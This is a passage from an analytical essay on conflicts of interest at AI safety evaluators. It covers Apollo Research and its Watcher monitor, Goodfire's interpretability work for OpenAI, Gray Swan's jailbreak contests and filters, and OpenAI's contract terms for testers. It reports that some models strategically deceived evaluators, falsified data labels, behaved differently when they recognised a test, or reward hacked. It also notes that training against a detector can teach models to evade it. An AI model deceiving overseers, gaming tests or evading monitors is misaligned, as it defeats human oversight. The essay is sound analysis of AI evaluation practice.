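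Hobbhahn's central claim is that customers' wishes and safety sometimes overlap enough for one product to serve both. A business that buys a monitor today mostly wants to stop an agent from leaking secrets or wrecking a database. Hobbhahn expects the first AGI systems to descend from today's models, so a company that learns to catch ordinary failures should learn something about catching a scheming AGI. Ordinary failures are also far more common, which gives the company more data and quicker feedback. Hobbhahn admits that the case for building products depends almost entirely on these lessons carrying over. If they don't, he considers it "an actively bad idea", because the profit motive would pull researchers away from the work that matters.

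Hobbhahn also argues that AI safety could become as large a share of an economy that runs on AI as IT security is of the IT market, about 5–10%. If so, the most influential safety organisations will probably be companies, and Hobbhahn wants them to be run by people who worry about catastrophe. Another argument is that automated safety research could use $10m to $100m of computing in 2026 or 2027, and investors tend to commit money faster than donors. Hobbhahn thinks ordinary profit-seeking firms might eventually enter the market, but too late and without the expertise to prepare for dangers that have not yet appeared.

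Hobbhahn warns that a company might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, find that they pay more for capability tests or training environments, and shift towards those. At every step, the company would have some argument that the extra revenue helps safety in the long run. Hobbhahn calls this motivated reasoning and is personally worried about it. Monitoring looked like the safest option, but nobody had yet shown in practice that it would work.

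One of several objections in the replies came from a commenter who was also thinking of building safety monitors, and who worried that they were really tools for making AI reliable enough to sell. If unreliability is keeping companies from using agents, a good monitor removes that brake on AI, makes the developers more profitable and helps pay for the next model. The commenter proposed asking whether an AI company that cared only about money would build the same thing. Apollo's side answered that monitors might well make commercial AI more effective, but were unlikely to advance the most capable models, which already have hundreds of people working on them full-time. The commenter replied that those people aren't all building monitors, and that higher profits for developers were the main worry. I think the commenter's argument is stronger, because the objection was mostly about money and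 the answer mostly addressed capabilities.

The same commenter thought a widely used monitor could help research by collecting realistic examples of AI misbehaviour. But the examples might contain customers' private code, which would make them hard to publish.

Another reply was that successful start-ups usually change their product at least once, so a founder who insists on the perfect safety product from the beginning may never find a customer. On this view, it would be better to sell whatever people want, grow, and return to safety with more money and staff. This may be good business advice, but it is close to the drift that Hobbhahn fears. Following it would also be awkward for an evaluator, because clients would have to wonder what the company might be selling next year.

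A third commenter asked why Apollo bothered to become a public benefit corporation, when the heads of ordinary companies already have plenty of freedom to put long-term aims first. A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up with that status, answered that no investor had seemed to care about it. That suggests the status does little to put investors off, but also that they don't expect it to restrain the company much.

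Hobbhahn asks whether profit will divert the company's effort from safety, but neither he nor the commenters discuss whether selling a product might change what an evaluator finds. A company could keep all of its effort on safety, as Hobbhahn hopes, and still describe a danger in the way that best suits its product.

### Selling to the client and to the client's customers

Apollo does more assessments for OpenAI than for any other developer. Its paper *A Science of Scheming* lists 18 assessments that contributed to developers' system cards between August 2024 and October 2026. Thirteen were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic, and one each for Google DeepMind and Meta. The list doesn't show which of them the developers paid for, but losing OpenAI would still be hard for Apollo because OpenAI accounts for over 70% of this work.

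Apollo does not appear to soften its findings to keep clients. In May 2025 it reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied, and four months later it assessed another Anthropic model. In September 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of test runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A more lenient evaluator could have presented this as a success, but Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because it had been given only three days and the model had voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41–51% of samples.

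Apollo has also criticised OpenAI more directly. In November, six Apollo staff began a four-month pilot inside OpenAI. By early December, Apollo was publicly saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Watcher gives Apollo an opposite incentive. If tests before release can't establish that a model is safe, monitoring the model in use becomes more important, and Apollo sells a monitor. The numbers Apollo published support the Astra conclusion well enough, but Apollo now has a commercial interest in answering "we cannot tell" that an evaluator with no monitor to sell would not have.

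Apollo's two businesses have used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, differently. Apollo's assessment in July found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. When Apollo announced the new version of Watcher Live, it cited deletions by Sol among the incidents that made monitoring necessary. Both statements can be true, since an agent can delete files carelessly without scheming, but the product announcement would worry readers whom the assessment had reassured.

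In the earlier example, which used invented figures, only the developer could buy the fix. Apollo can sell Watcher to every company that uses the developer's agents, so one alarming public report might bring in many buyers at once. If an unfavourable report costs Apollo $3m in expected renewals, as in that example, and each new Watcher customer is worth $50,000 in profit, sixty extra customers would cover the loss. Apollo is also working on ways to estimate what agents' bad actions cost an organisation, because security buyers find it hard to judge what a monitor is worth. Such estimates would be valuable to everyone, but Apollo has an obvious interest in high ones.

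Apollo's evaluation and monitoring businesses moved closer together in 2026, when it tested monitors for two AI developers. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes its July test of a feature that controls what Anthropic's coding agent may do. Anthropic adopted Apollo's recommendations, and Apollo planned to use the lessons in Watcher. In September, Apollo tested a monitoring feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and then worked with OpenAI to mitigate the problems it had found. In its accounts of the two pilots, Apollo doesn't give a price or say whether the same contract covered both the testing and the help with fixes.

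Watcher works with both companies' coding agents and does a similar job to the features Apollo tested, so Apollo was examining partial substitutes for its own product. Apollo had a motive to find fault, because a business has more reason to install Watcher if OpenAI's built-in monitor is weak. It also learned how its competitors' monitors fail. But helping OpenAI improve its monitor makes Watcher less necessary, and a company that cared only about Watcher's sales would have had little reason to do it.

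Apollo could face a self-review conflict if it judges a monitor repaired with its own advice, because an unfavourable result would reflect partly on Apollo. This is a realistic prospect because in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, which Apollo published in November 2026, Monika Jotautaitė proposes that embedded evaluators should test developers' claims about their internal monitors.

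Apollo also depends on the developers as suppliers. By default, Watcher Live uses an OpenAI model for its first screening and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for the final decision. A finding that Claude models deceive their overseers would increase demand for monitors but also cast doubt on a monitor that runs on Claude. Customers can reduce this problem by choosing other models, but Watcher still has to connect to Claude Code and Codex, and the developers control how easy that is. OpenAI also incidentally helps market Watcher, because the Apollo web page that advertises it carries praise for Apollo's research from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders.

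### What the rules leave open

Apollo wrote its payment policy before it had a product, and the rules mostly cover money that Apollo or its staff receive from a developer.

| Safeguard | Dependence on repeat business | Selling remediation | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee at market value | Partly covered: no hidden gift, but Apollo can still lose the contract | Open | Open |
| No contingent fees | Partly covered: no payment for a verdict, but a verdict may affect renewal | Open: later sales of Watcher are not part of the fee | Open |
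| No other grants or investment from clients | Partly covered: removes other financial levers | Open: a product sale is neither a grant nor an investment | Open |
| Recusal of staff with a financial interest in the client | Covers personal holdings only | Open: shares in Apollo don't count | Open |
| No work that misrepresents results | Covers false reports, but not choice of emphasis | Same | Same |
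| Mission seats | Indirect: directors can object but may lose the vote | Indirect | Indirect |

The refusal of other investment is probably the strongest of these rules, because it prevents OpenAI from becoming a part-owner of its own evaluator. It doesn't cover a fund that owns shares in both Apollo and a developer. Recusal works well for an employee who holds Anthropic shares, but it wouldn't help with an interest in Watcher's success, because Apollo can't realistically recuse everyone who benefits when Apollo does well.

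Separating the people who evaluate from the people who sell would address the second and third columns more directly. In January Apollo promised a "separate product arm", but *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a single monitoring team with research and product subteams that "feed into each other". This structure makes sense for building a good monitor, but it is also how lessons from testing a client's monitor would reach Watcher.

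The scheming assessments are less closely tied to the product. *About Apollo* lists Alexander Meinke, the head of research, under Science. It lists Hobbhahn, the chief executive, under both Leadership and Monitoring & Product, so he also works on the side of the company that sells Watcher.

Apollo's payment policy, conversion announcement and May update do not include a rule separating the evaluation and Watcher teams. They contain no ban on moving a client's confidential information from a test into Watcher, no cooling-off period for staff who change teams, and no promise to disclose in an assessment that the developer buys Watcher. Apollo described the published conflict rules as only "some details" of its internal policy, so it may have stricter rules that clients know about but the public doesn't.

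Kalkar and colleagues propose banning evaluators from selling repairs to the developers they test. Under that ban, Apollo could still sell Watcher to a bank or a retailer, but not to OpenAI or Anthropic. The ban might also rule out the September arrangement if the help with mitigation was paid work. Apollo would have to give up some potential sales, because in January it planned to offer its product first to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which describes the developers it evaluates.

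## Goodfire: an assessor that sells tools to the developers it examines

Goodfire is one of the four outside organisations that OpenAI admitted as embedded assessors in November 2026, along with Apollo, METR and a research group called Transluce. Apollo could move its evaluators and its Watcher team into separate companies, but Goodfire would find such a split much harder because it examines models with the same product that it sells.

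### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't interpret directly. Goodfire's first product, Ember, came out in December 2024. It used a second network to break each list into a few recurring patterns, or features, some of which matched ideas people recognise, such as sarcasm or a request for code. A user could search for a feature, see when it was active, and turn it up or down to change how the model behaved.

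The same control in a tool like this can be used both to find a fault and to repair it. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, describes how a tester can adjust features to provoke harmful answers, while a developer can prevent such answers by strengthening the features behind refusals. Goodfire has also used interpretability in training to halve one language model's hallucinations (confident false statements).

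Goodfire charged between $0.35 and $1.90 per million tokens for Ember, depending on the size of the model. Its newer platform, Silico, which helps customers run experiments on their models, costs businesses $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Goodfire also sells research projects staffed by its own engineers, which can easily cost seven figures. A $1m project brings in about as much as 83 Silico users do in a year. Goodfire has a public benefit charter and planned special prices and grants for safety work.

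Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, among its partners, though it doesn't say which of them pay. Much of this work has little to do with AI safety. In one project, Goodfire studied a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Apollo, another of OpenAI's assessors, has used Goodfire's tools as an early Ember partner.

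Investors have put at least $207m into Goodfire in three rounds:

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7m | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50m | Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150m | B Capital |

Goodfire's last funding round valued it at $1.25bn, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. If investors expect a company like this to be worth ten times its annual revenue (an invented but not outlandish multiple), Goodfire would need $125m a year, which means 125 projects at $1m each or about 10,400 Silico users. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so assessing them could never bring in that much. OpenAI is probably worth more to Goodfire as a famous customer than as a source of fees.

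In 2023, before starting Goodfire, its chief executive Eric Ho argued that for-profit organisations could grow much faster than non-profits, and that start-ups working on short-term safety problems would end up well placed to tackle long-term ones. Hobbhahn later made much the same argument for Apollo's conversion.

### Debugging for OpenAI

OpenAI said that embedded assessors would "give people a clearer view" of how developers manage risks, as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the summary of *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI says that all four organisations will "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards.

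Three of the assignments fit this description reasonably well. Apollo will assess four claims, including the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their overseers, and will publish two reports. METR will search for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, intended to give both the company and the public independent insights.

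Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes this description and comments that it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", while welcoming the extra help with interpretability.

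Goodfire's work seems closer to debugging than to an audit for outsiders. An audit judges a claim that somebody wants to rely on, whether or not the judgement is welcome, while debugging ends when a fault is fixed. Goodfire could therefore do the job perfectly without any outsider learning how bad the fault had been. People would notice if Apollo failed to publish one of its two reports, but OpenAI announced no particular report from Goodfire, so nobody would know to look for one.

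OpenAI did not give a price when it described the assignment, so Goodfire could be working for free, and "contract work" might be the wrong term. Goodfire would still have a commercial interest, because it hopes to sell tools to people who train large models and would learn a great deal from watching OpenAI train one.

### When the detector is also the repair

Self-review is more of a problem for Goodfire than for an evaluator that only gives advice. If Goodfire monitors a training run with its own platform, suggests a change and later reports that the run looks better, it is using its own tool to judge its own advice. A reader would want to know whether another method gave the same answer.

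Apart from concerns about money, there is a technical reason to want this. A developer can train a model by rewarding it when a detector flags nothing. The model may then learn to stop misbehaving, or to misbehave in ways the detector misses, and the detector would flag nothing in either case. OpenAI did not say in its description of the assignment whether it would train models this way, but Goodfire sells interpretability for shaping models as well as for monitoring them.

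An evaluator can guard against misplaced trust in a single instrument by corroborating its findings with independent methods, as Anthropic did when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one model to translate activations into ordinary sentences and another to turn the sentences back into activations. The closer the reconstruction comes to the original, the more information the sentences must contain. Using this method, the researchers found cases where Claude's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention one. Anthropic was examining its own model, so this was hardly a third-party evaluation, but Goodfire could follow the same procedure and leave the independent check to someone who doesn't sell Silico.

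### Anthropic's shares and OpenAI's interest

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire's Series A round. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said interpretability research was "among the best bets" for making models understandable. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, calls the investment Anthropic's first direct one in another company. Goodfire's announcement did not give the size of the stake.

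Anthropic probably still holds its stake in Goodfire. In November 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, still described Goodfire as "Anthropic-backed". Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the investors in its February Series B, but the list ended with "and others", and a shareholder that doesn't invest in a new round keeps its existing shares. If Anthropic bought nothing in that round, the new shares would have reduced its percentage by about a ninth. A 2% holding, for example, would have become roughly 1.8%.

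It is unclear which way Anthropic's stake would bias a finding about OpenAI. Anthropic gains as a shareholder when Goodfire has a satisfied customer, but it also competes with OpenAI and gains when Goodfire finds something embarrassing. The rivalry surely matters more to it than a small holding. OpenAI might also worry about Anthropic learning its secrets, although small shareholders don't normally see what a company learns from its customers, and OpenAI gave Goodfire access anyway. The stake would matter much more if Goodfire assessed Anthropic, an arrangement that Apollo's ban on investment from its clients would rule out.

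(Goodfire and Apollo also have an investor in common, Juniper Ventures. Two of OpenAI's four assessors therefore share a part-owner.)

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. In September Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), about detectors for models that cheat to earn a better score, and used OpenAI's most serious breach as its opening example. The research was useful and addressed an urgent problem, but it was also excellent advertising to OpenAI.

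The best available explanation of why no purchase followed is second-hand, from Mowshowitz's summary of the news reports. He writes that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. "Valuable" could mean more useful to AI safety or worth more to shareholders, and Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge the motives. The talks had also covered a possible partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, so the November assignment may have come out of them.

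A possible buyer can influence an evaluator far more than a client can. OpenAI's reported price was at least $3.75bn above Goodfire's February valuation. If an unfavourable public finding reduced the chance of a new offer at that price by just one percentage point, Goodfire's shareholders would lose $37.5m in expected value, more than twelve times the $3m renewal penalty in the earlier invented example. But this calculation assumes that the shareholders want to sell. If Goodfire's leaders refused because they think the company is worth more than $5bn on its own, losing the chance of another offer costs them nothing. The refusal therefore counts somewhat in Goodfire's favour, though its investors and staff, who might have made a lot of money from a sale, may not all agree with it.

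### Is it independent assessment?

The case for the arrangement is mostly practical. Studying the inside of a frontier model takes unusual expertise and a great deal of computing power. Goodfire has both, and in a February 2026 publication it described recording activations from a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). If only commercial firms can do this well, a rule against commercial assessors would leave OpenAI with worse tools.

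A warning during a training run may also let OpenAI's researchers fix the problem before they finish the model, whereas a public report three months later would mainly help them with the next one. OpenAI's staff may also speak more freely to a colleague helping them than to someone judging their work.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with trained versions for popular open models. A non-profit with enough computing power and access to OpenAI's activations could build something similar. Goodfire may still do it better because of its skill and equipment, but OpenAI could partly offset that advantage by lending computing power to an outsider with nothing to sell.

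Interpretability is also a young science, and experts disagree about how much its tools reveal. In October Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word post that researchers had misread much of what looks tangled inside neural networks. In an early image-recognition model, for example, a neuron that responded to both cars and cats was detecting a V shape common to both. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the acquisition talks, but *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

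If Hilton is even roughly right, "our tools found nothing" is weak evidence that a model is safe. Saying so is harder for Goodfire than for an evaluator with no product, because Goodfire would be admitting the limits of what it sells to an audience that includes its future customers. It also has much more reason to publicise problems its tools catch, which show that the tools work, than problems they missed and OpenAI's staff found some other way.

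None of this makes the work less useful to OpenAI, and the second practical argument is still a good one. But it is an argument for hiring Goodfire, which OpenAI could have announced as a research partnership. By listing Goodfire as an independent assessor, OpenAI increased the number of organisations from three to four without adding one whose main job is to inform the public.

### What Goodfire and OpenAI could disclose

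To assess any conflict of interest, readers would need to know the price of the assignment, whether the contract includes access to Silico, and how much of Goodfire's revenue comes from OpenAI. They would also need to know the size of Anthropic's stake and whether it comes with a board seat or any right to information.

The acquisition talks also need a clearer ending. Goodfire could promise not to reopen them until a year after its last published finding about OpenAI, which would act as a cooling-off period for the whole company. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the promise would fit there.

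A count of all the problems Goodfire finds might help readers most. Suppose Goodfire reports twenty problems to OpenAI's researchers and publishes three. The three could be the worst, the most flattering to Goodfire's tools or the least awkward for OpenAI, and an outsider can't tell which. Goodfire could publish the total, the number it considered serious, the number OpenAI had fixed and who checked the fixes, without revealing anything about how OpenAI trains its models.

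## Gray Swan and other security firms that sell both the attack test and the defence

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, attacks a client's AI system, reports the weaknesses and offers a filter that blocks attacks of the same kind. It presents this combination as its main selling point, whereas Apollo added Watcher to an established evaluation business. Gray Swan's *Close the AI Attack Surface* uses the slogan "Every vulnerability Shade finds becomes a defense Cygnal enforces", where Shade is the company's automated attacker and Cygnal is its filter.

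Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, and its co-founders include Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, and Zico Kolter, the chief scientist. According to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company raised $40m in May 2026 in a round led by the venture firms Wing and Madrona. At the time, it had more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and 11 recent system cards cited its work. Its home page also displays the logos of Google DeepMind, Amazon and the AI Security Institute under the words "Trusted by", though a logo doesn't show what the institute used or whether it paid.

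### A contest that supplies two products

Gray Swan finds many of its attacks through the Arena, an online contest in which people win money by getting AI models to break their rules. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results, lists 19 contests since September 2024, with 147 models tested and more than $1m paid in prizes. The largest offered $300,000 in October 2026 for attacks on AI agents. The AI developers Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

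Contestants have no reason to be lenient, because they earn money only when their attacks succeed. Gray Swan also hides the models' names from them, so they can't favour a sponsor. They therefore feel little of the pressure to win repeat business that evaluators usually face.

But Link reports that the Arena has also produced more than a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train its products Cygnal and Shade. The developers' prize money therefore helps pay for the training data for a filter that Gray Swan sells to other companies.

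That material is worth more while competitors don't have it, and Gray Swan advertises that most of the attacks it tests with "haven't been published yet". Secrecy has a safety benefit, since criminals can't copy attacks they haven't seen. But Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to publish less than researchers would like, because a full account would help competitors improve their filters.

Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, and some of the models lack their usual safeguards. Developers probably learn more from these contests than from the public ones, but outsiders learn about the private contests only if the developer publishes the results.

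Gray Swan's *Free to Start, Built to Scale* outlines the company's prices, although it uses older product names and may be out of date. The filter is free for the first 50 million tokens, after which the price rises with use. Clients pay for Shade by the assessment or by the number of models tested, and negotiate a price for private attacks by human experts. Gray Swan's investors are probably counting on Cygnal's recurring income more than on testing fees.

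### Why security clients want both

A company that pays someone to attack its systems wants to fix the weaknesses before a criminal finds them, so in computer security one supplier commonly helps with both the testing and the repairs. With AI, using one supplier can also be faster. Attackers adapt to each new model, and a team that has just discovered an attack can train a filter against it before most other vendors have heard of it.

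The client can also protect itself fairly well against overselling. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* promises severity ratings, a prioritised repair plan, raw data and transcripts that the client can reproduce. If Gray Swan exaggerates a weakness, the client's engineers can replay the attack to check. The client knows what Gray Swan sells and can buy another firm's filter or hire another tester next year. A hurried client may still buy whatever the repair plan recommends, but it has good reason to check first because it will bear much of the loss if the filter fails.

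### When the report reaches other readers

Gray Swan also markets these private tests as "credible third-party validation" that will give a client's board and customers confidence. The board and customers are much less able to judge the results than the client's engineers, because they may see only the executive summary, can't replay the attacks, and may not know who supplied the filter.

Suppose Gray Swan tests a hospital's chatbot and finds forty weaknesses. The hospital installs Cygnal, Gray Swan's own filter, and Gray Swan tests again and finds two. The second test is useful to the hospital, which wanted the known weaknesses fixed and now knows that most of them are. But if the hospital sends the second report to its insurer, the insurer is reading Gray Swan's judgement of its own product. The report would show that the filter stops attacks Gray Swan knows about, but the insurer needs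 to know about the ones Gray Swan missed.

Gray Swan once distinguished its work from this kind of assurance. In 2024 California was debating SB 1047, an AI safety bill associated with Dan Hendrycks, then an adviser to Gray Swan and a shareholder. Fortune (2024) reported that critics saw a conflict of interest because, they said, the bill would require companies to use auditing tools. Hendrycks gave up the shares and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. Gray Swan (2024) said, "We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company". The governor vetoed the bill that September.

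The company now sells evaluations with documentation that "satisfies regulators and auditors", according to Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Supplying evidence to an auditor is different from being one, so Gray Swan hasn't strictly broken its word. But in 2024 it also described its business model as independent of the bill's provisions. It could hardly call itself independent of regulation in general today, when its home page offers to help businesses prepare for "AI insurance and regulatory requirements".

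Gray Swan's work for developers has also become part of its sales pitch. When Wing invested in the company, Wing partner Jake Flomenberg noted that developers name Gray Swan in their system cards, and said that corporate security teams were now applying "that same bar" to their own AI. Gray Swan would therefore lose an advertisement as well as a fee if a developer stopped using it. Its *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats* describes the company as "cited in all model system cards", a much broader claim than Link's count of 11 supports.

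### Before and after the filter

Security firms usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a model break its rules. A vendor can measure this rate before and after installing its filter, then advertise the difference. Even if both rates are accurate, the comparison may make the filter look more effective than it is.

The value of such a test depends largely on who chose the attacks. Gray Swan trains both Shade and Cygnal on attacks from the Arena, so when Shade tests a system that Cygnal protects, the attack tool and the filter share training material. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists "robust methodological independence" among the benefits of outside assessment, and this pairing offers little of this. A vendor can reduce the problem by testing only with attacks kept out of the filter's training.

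Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of attacks succeed against a model with no filter. Three tests of the same filter might then give these results:

| Attacks used in the test | Success rate before | Success rate after | Reduction | Chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own, which the filter trained on | 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 5% |
| New ones from an outside team | 5% | 1% | 80% | 39% |
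| New ones from an outside team that can adapt to the filter | 5% | 2.5% | 50% | 72% |

The vendor would advertise the 98%. A business facing determined attackers should care more about the bottom right-hand figure, because a criminal who fails once will try again. Without the filter that chance would be 92%, so the filter still helps. The last column assumes each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Real attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chance of success, but a model that refuses one request will often refuse similar ones, which lowers it.

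Attack success rates depend heavily on whether they are measured per attempt or per participant. Gray Swan reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded in its latest contest, held in November 2026. It also reports that 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke at least one model. A vendor would quote the first figure to reassure customers and the second to sell them a filter. Gray Swan deserves some credit for publishing both.

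Its chart of safeguards against chemical weapons misuse gives only the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan also sells a measure of how much effort an attacker needs, which is more useful for judging the risk from persistent attackers.

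A success rate also leaves out false alarms. A filter that blocked every message would stop every attack but make the system unusable. Gray Swan claims in an older price list that its filter blocked 99.98% of attacks, but a buyer would need to know how many harmless requests it blocked in the same test. On its home page, the company claims the highest block rate and the lowest false positive rate on the market. To check this, a buyer would need to know which rivals it tested, with what settings, and on which attacks. Gray Swan also warns that other vendors' filters learned from attacks that "stopped working months ago", and a block rate measured months ago is out of date for the same reason.

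A filter looks most effective when it is added to a model with weak safeguards. If the client's system already has safeguards from the model's developer, the fair comparison is between that system with and without the filter.

On 2 December, Gray Swan added to its tracker a result for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)" on its benchmark of attacks on agents. The label suggests a version of the model that Gray Swan has hardened itself, a service it sells to developers of open models. In the contest that ended five days earlier, the model listed simply as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. If Gray Swan did harden the new version, it ran the contest, wrote the benchmark and improved a model listed on it, though the entry at least discloses its involvement by name.

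An outside retest would deal with most of these problems. A tester with no filter to sell could write new attacks, adapt them to the defence, send ordinary requests to count false alarms, and try several vendors' filters on the same system. The tester would also need the right to publish the results even if Cygnal did not come first. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private, so outsiders can't rerun them, but it could share them with a tester under a non-disclosure agreement.

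### Kolter's seat at OpenAI

Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). He leads its Safety and Security Committee, which had four members in November 2025 and can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe (Fortune, 2025). He sits on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI and attends the for-profit company's board meetings as an observer. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still named him as the committee's chair in September 2026. Datadog's speaker profile, *Zico Kolter*, also lists him as head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch.

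OpenAI is a customer of Gray Swan and has cited its tests in system cards. If the committee relies on those tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, Kolter is judging his own company's work. OpenAI's staff might also hesitate to drop a supplier co-founded by the person who can stop their next release. There is no sign that Gray Swan won OpenAI's business through Kolter's position, and Anthropic and Meta use it without any such tie. A safety committee also benefits from a member who knows how people break models.

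The arrangement is perhaps more awkward for OpenAI's rivals, which let Gray Swan attack their models, sometimes before release, while one of its founders sits on OpenAI's board. Their contracts presumably restrict what Gray Swan can pass on, and the rivals evidently find the risk acceptable.

In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, and publicly stated that he would take no part in OpenAI matters or model evaluations in that government role. A similarly specific statement about Kolter could say that he leaves the room when OpenAI discusses Gray Swan's contracts. Excluding him whenever the committee discusses Gray Swan's results would be harder, because a small committee would lose one of its best-qualified members when it needed him. It would be better to disclose the connection and have another member lead those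 discussions.

### Who owns the testers

None of the investors Gray Swan named in May is a frontier developer, but one is the investment arm of Snowflake, a data company that has built Gray Swan's filter, Cygnal, into its platform. If Gray Swan tested an AI application running on Snowflake, it would be examining both a shareholder's platform and its own filter.

Other testing firms are no longer independent. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, bought the AI testing company Robust Intelligence in 2024. Cisco depends very little on any one AI developer's fees, but it has a protection product to sell and a large sales force to sell it. Frontier's *Cisco Links Mythos AI Red Teaming to Agent Economics* (2026) reports that Cisco is adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos to that product, AI Defense. A client whose agents run on Claude could then be using one Anthropic model to look for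 faults in another.

OpenAI went further in March 2026, announcing that it was buying Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used Promptfoo's tools to find and fix weaknesses in AI applications. OpenAI planned to build the tools into its platform for creating and running AI agents once the purchase closed. The plan included reports to help customers meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations".

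A bank could then build an agent on OpenAI's platform, test it with OpenAI's tool and show its regulator the report. The bank would have good reason to want accurate results, and so would OpenAI, which doesn't want its customers' agents to leak data. But OpenAI would also prefer tests that trace failures to the bank's settings rather than to the model. Promptfoo's main tool is open source, and OpenAI promised to keep developing it that way, so anyone who suspects bias can read the code and run the same tests on models from several developers.

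## The terms on which OpenAI and Anthropic admit evaluators, and the evaluators' own standard

Even an evaluator that no developer owns has to sign a contract with a developer before it can examine an unreleased model. The contract determines what the evaluator may look at, which staff it may talk to and how much it may publish. OpenAI released some sample clauses in November 2025. Much more became public after September 2026, when leaders of several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside their companies and evaluators began to publish the terms they had accepted.

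### OpenAI's contract for ordinary testing

OpenAI has released sample clauses from its agreements with organisations that test models before release. The clauses require testers to get OpenAI's approval for what they publish, and they treat the agreement's terms as confidential. A tester bound by the confidentiality clause needs OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it agreed to leave out.

Another clause lets researchers publish non-commercial results without approval if the results came from a version the public can already use. If a tester catches an early version of a model lying to its users and OpenAI retrains the model before release, the tester needs OpenAI's consent to describe the lie, because the public never gets the early version. Most confidentiality duties under the agreement end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

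For an evaluator with a product, the restriction on commercial use probably matters most. The tester may not use OpenAI's confidential information "commercially or otherwise" except to do the work for OpenAI. A tester that discovers how OpenAI's monitor fails therefore can't use that finding in its own monitor. Apollo planned to use what it had learned from testing Anthropic's coding agent in roughly this way, so Anthropic presumably agreed to looser terms. The clause doesn't stop a tester from selling OpenAI a product the tester already has.

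### Letting evaluators inside

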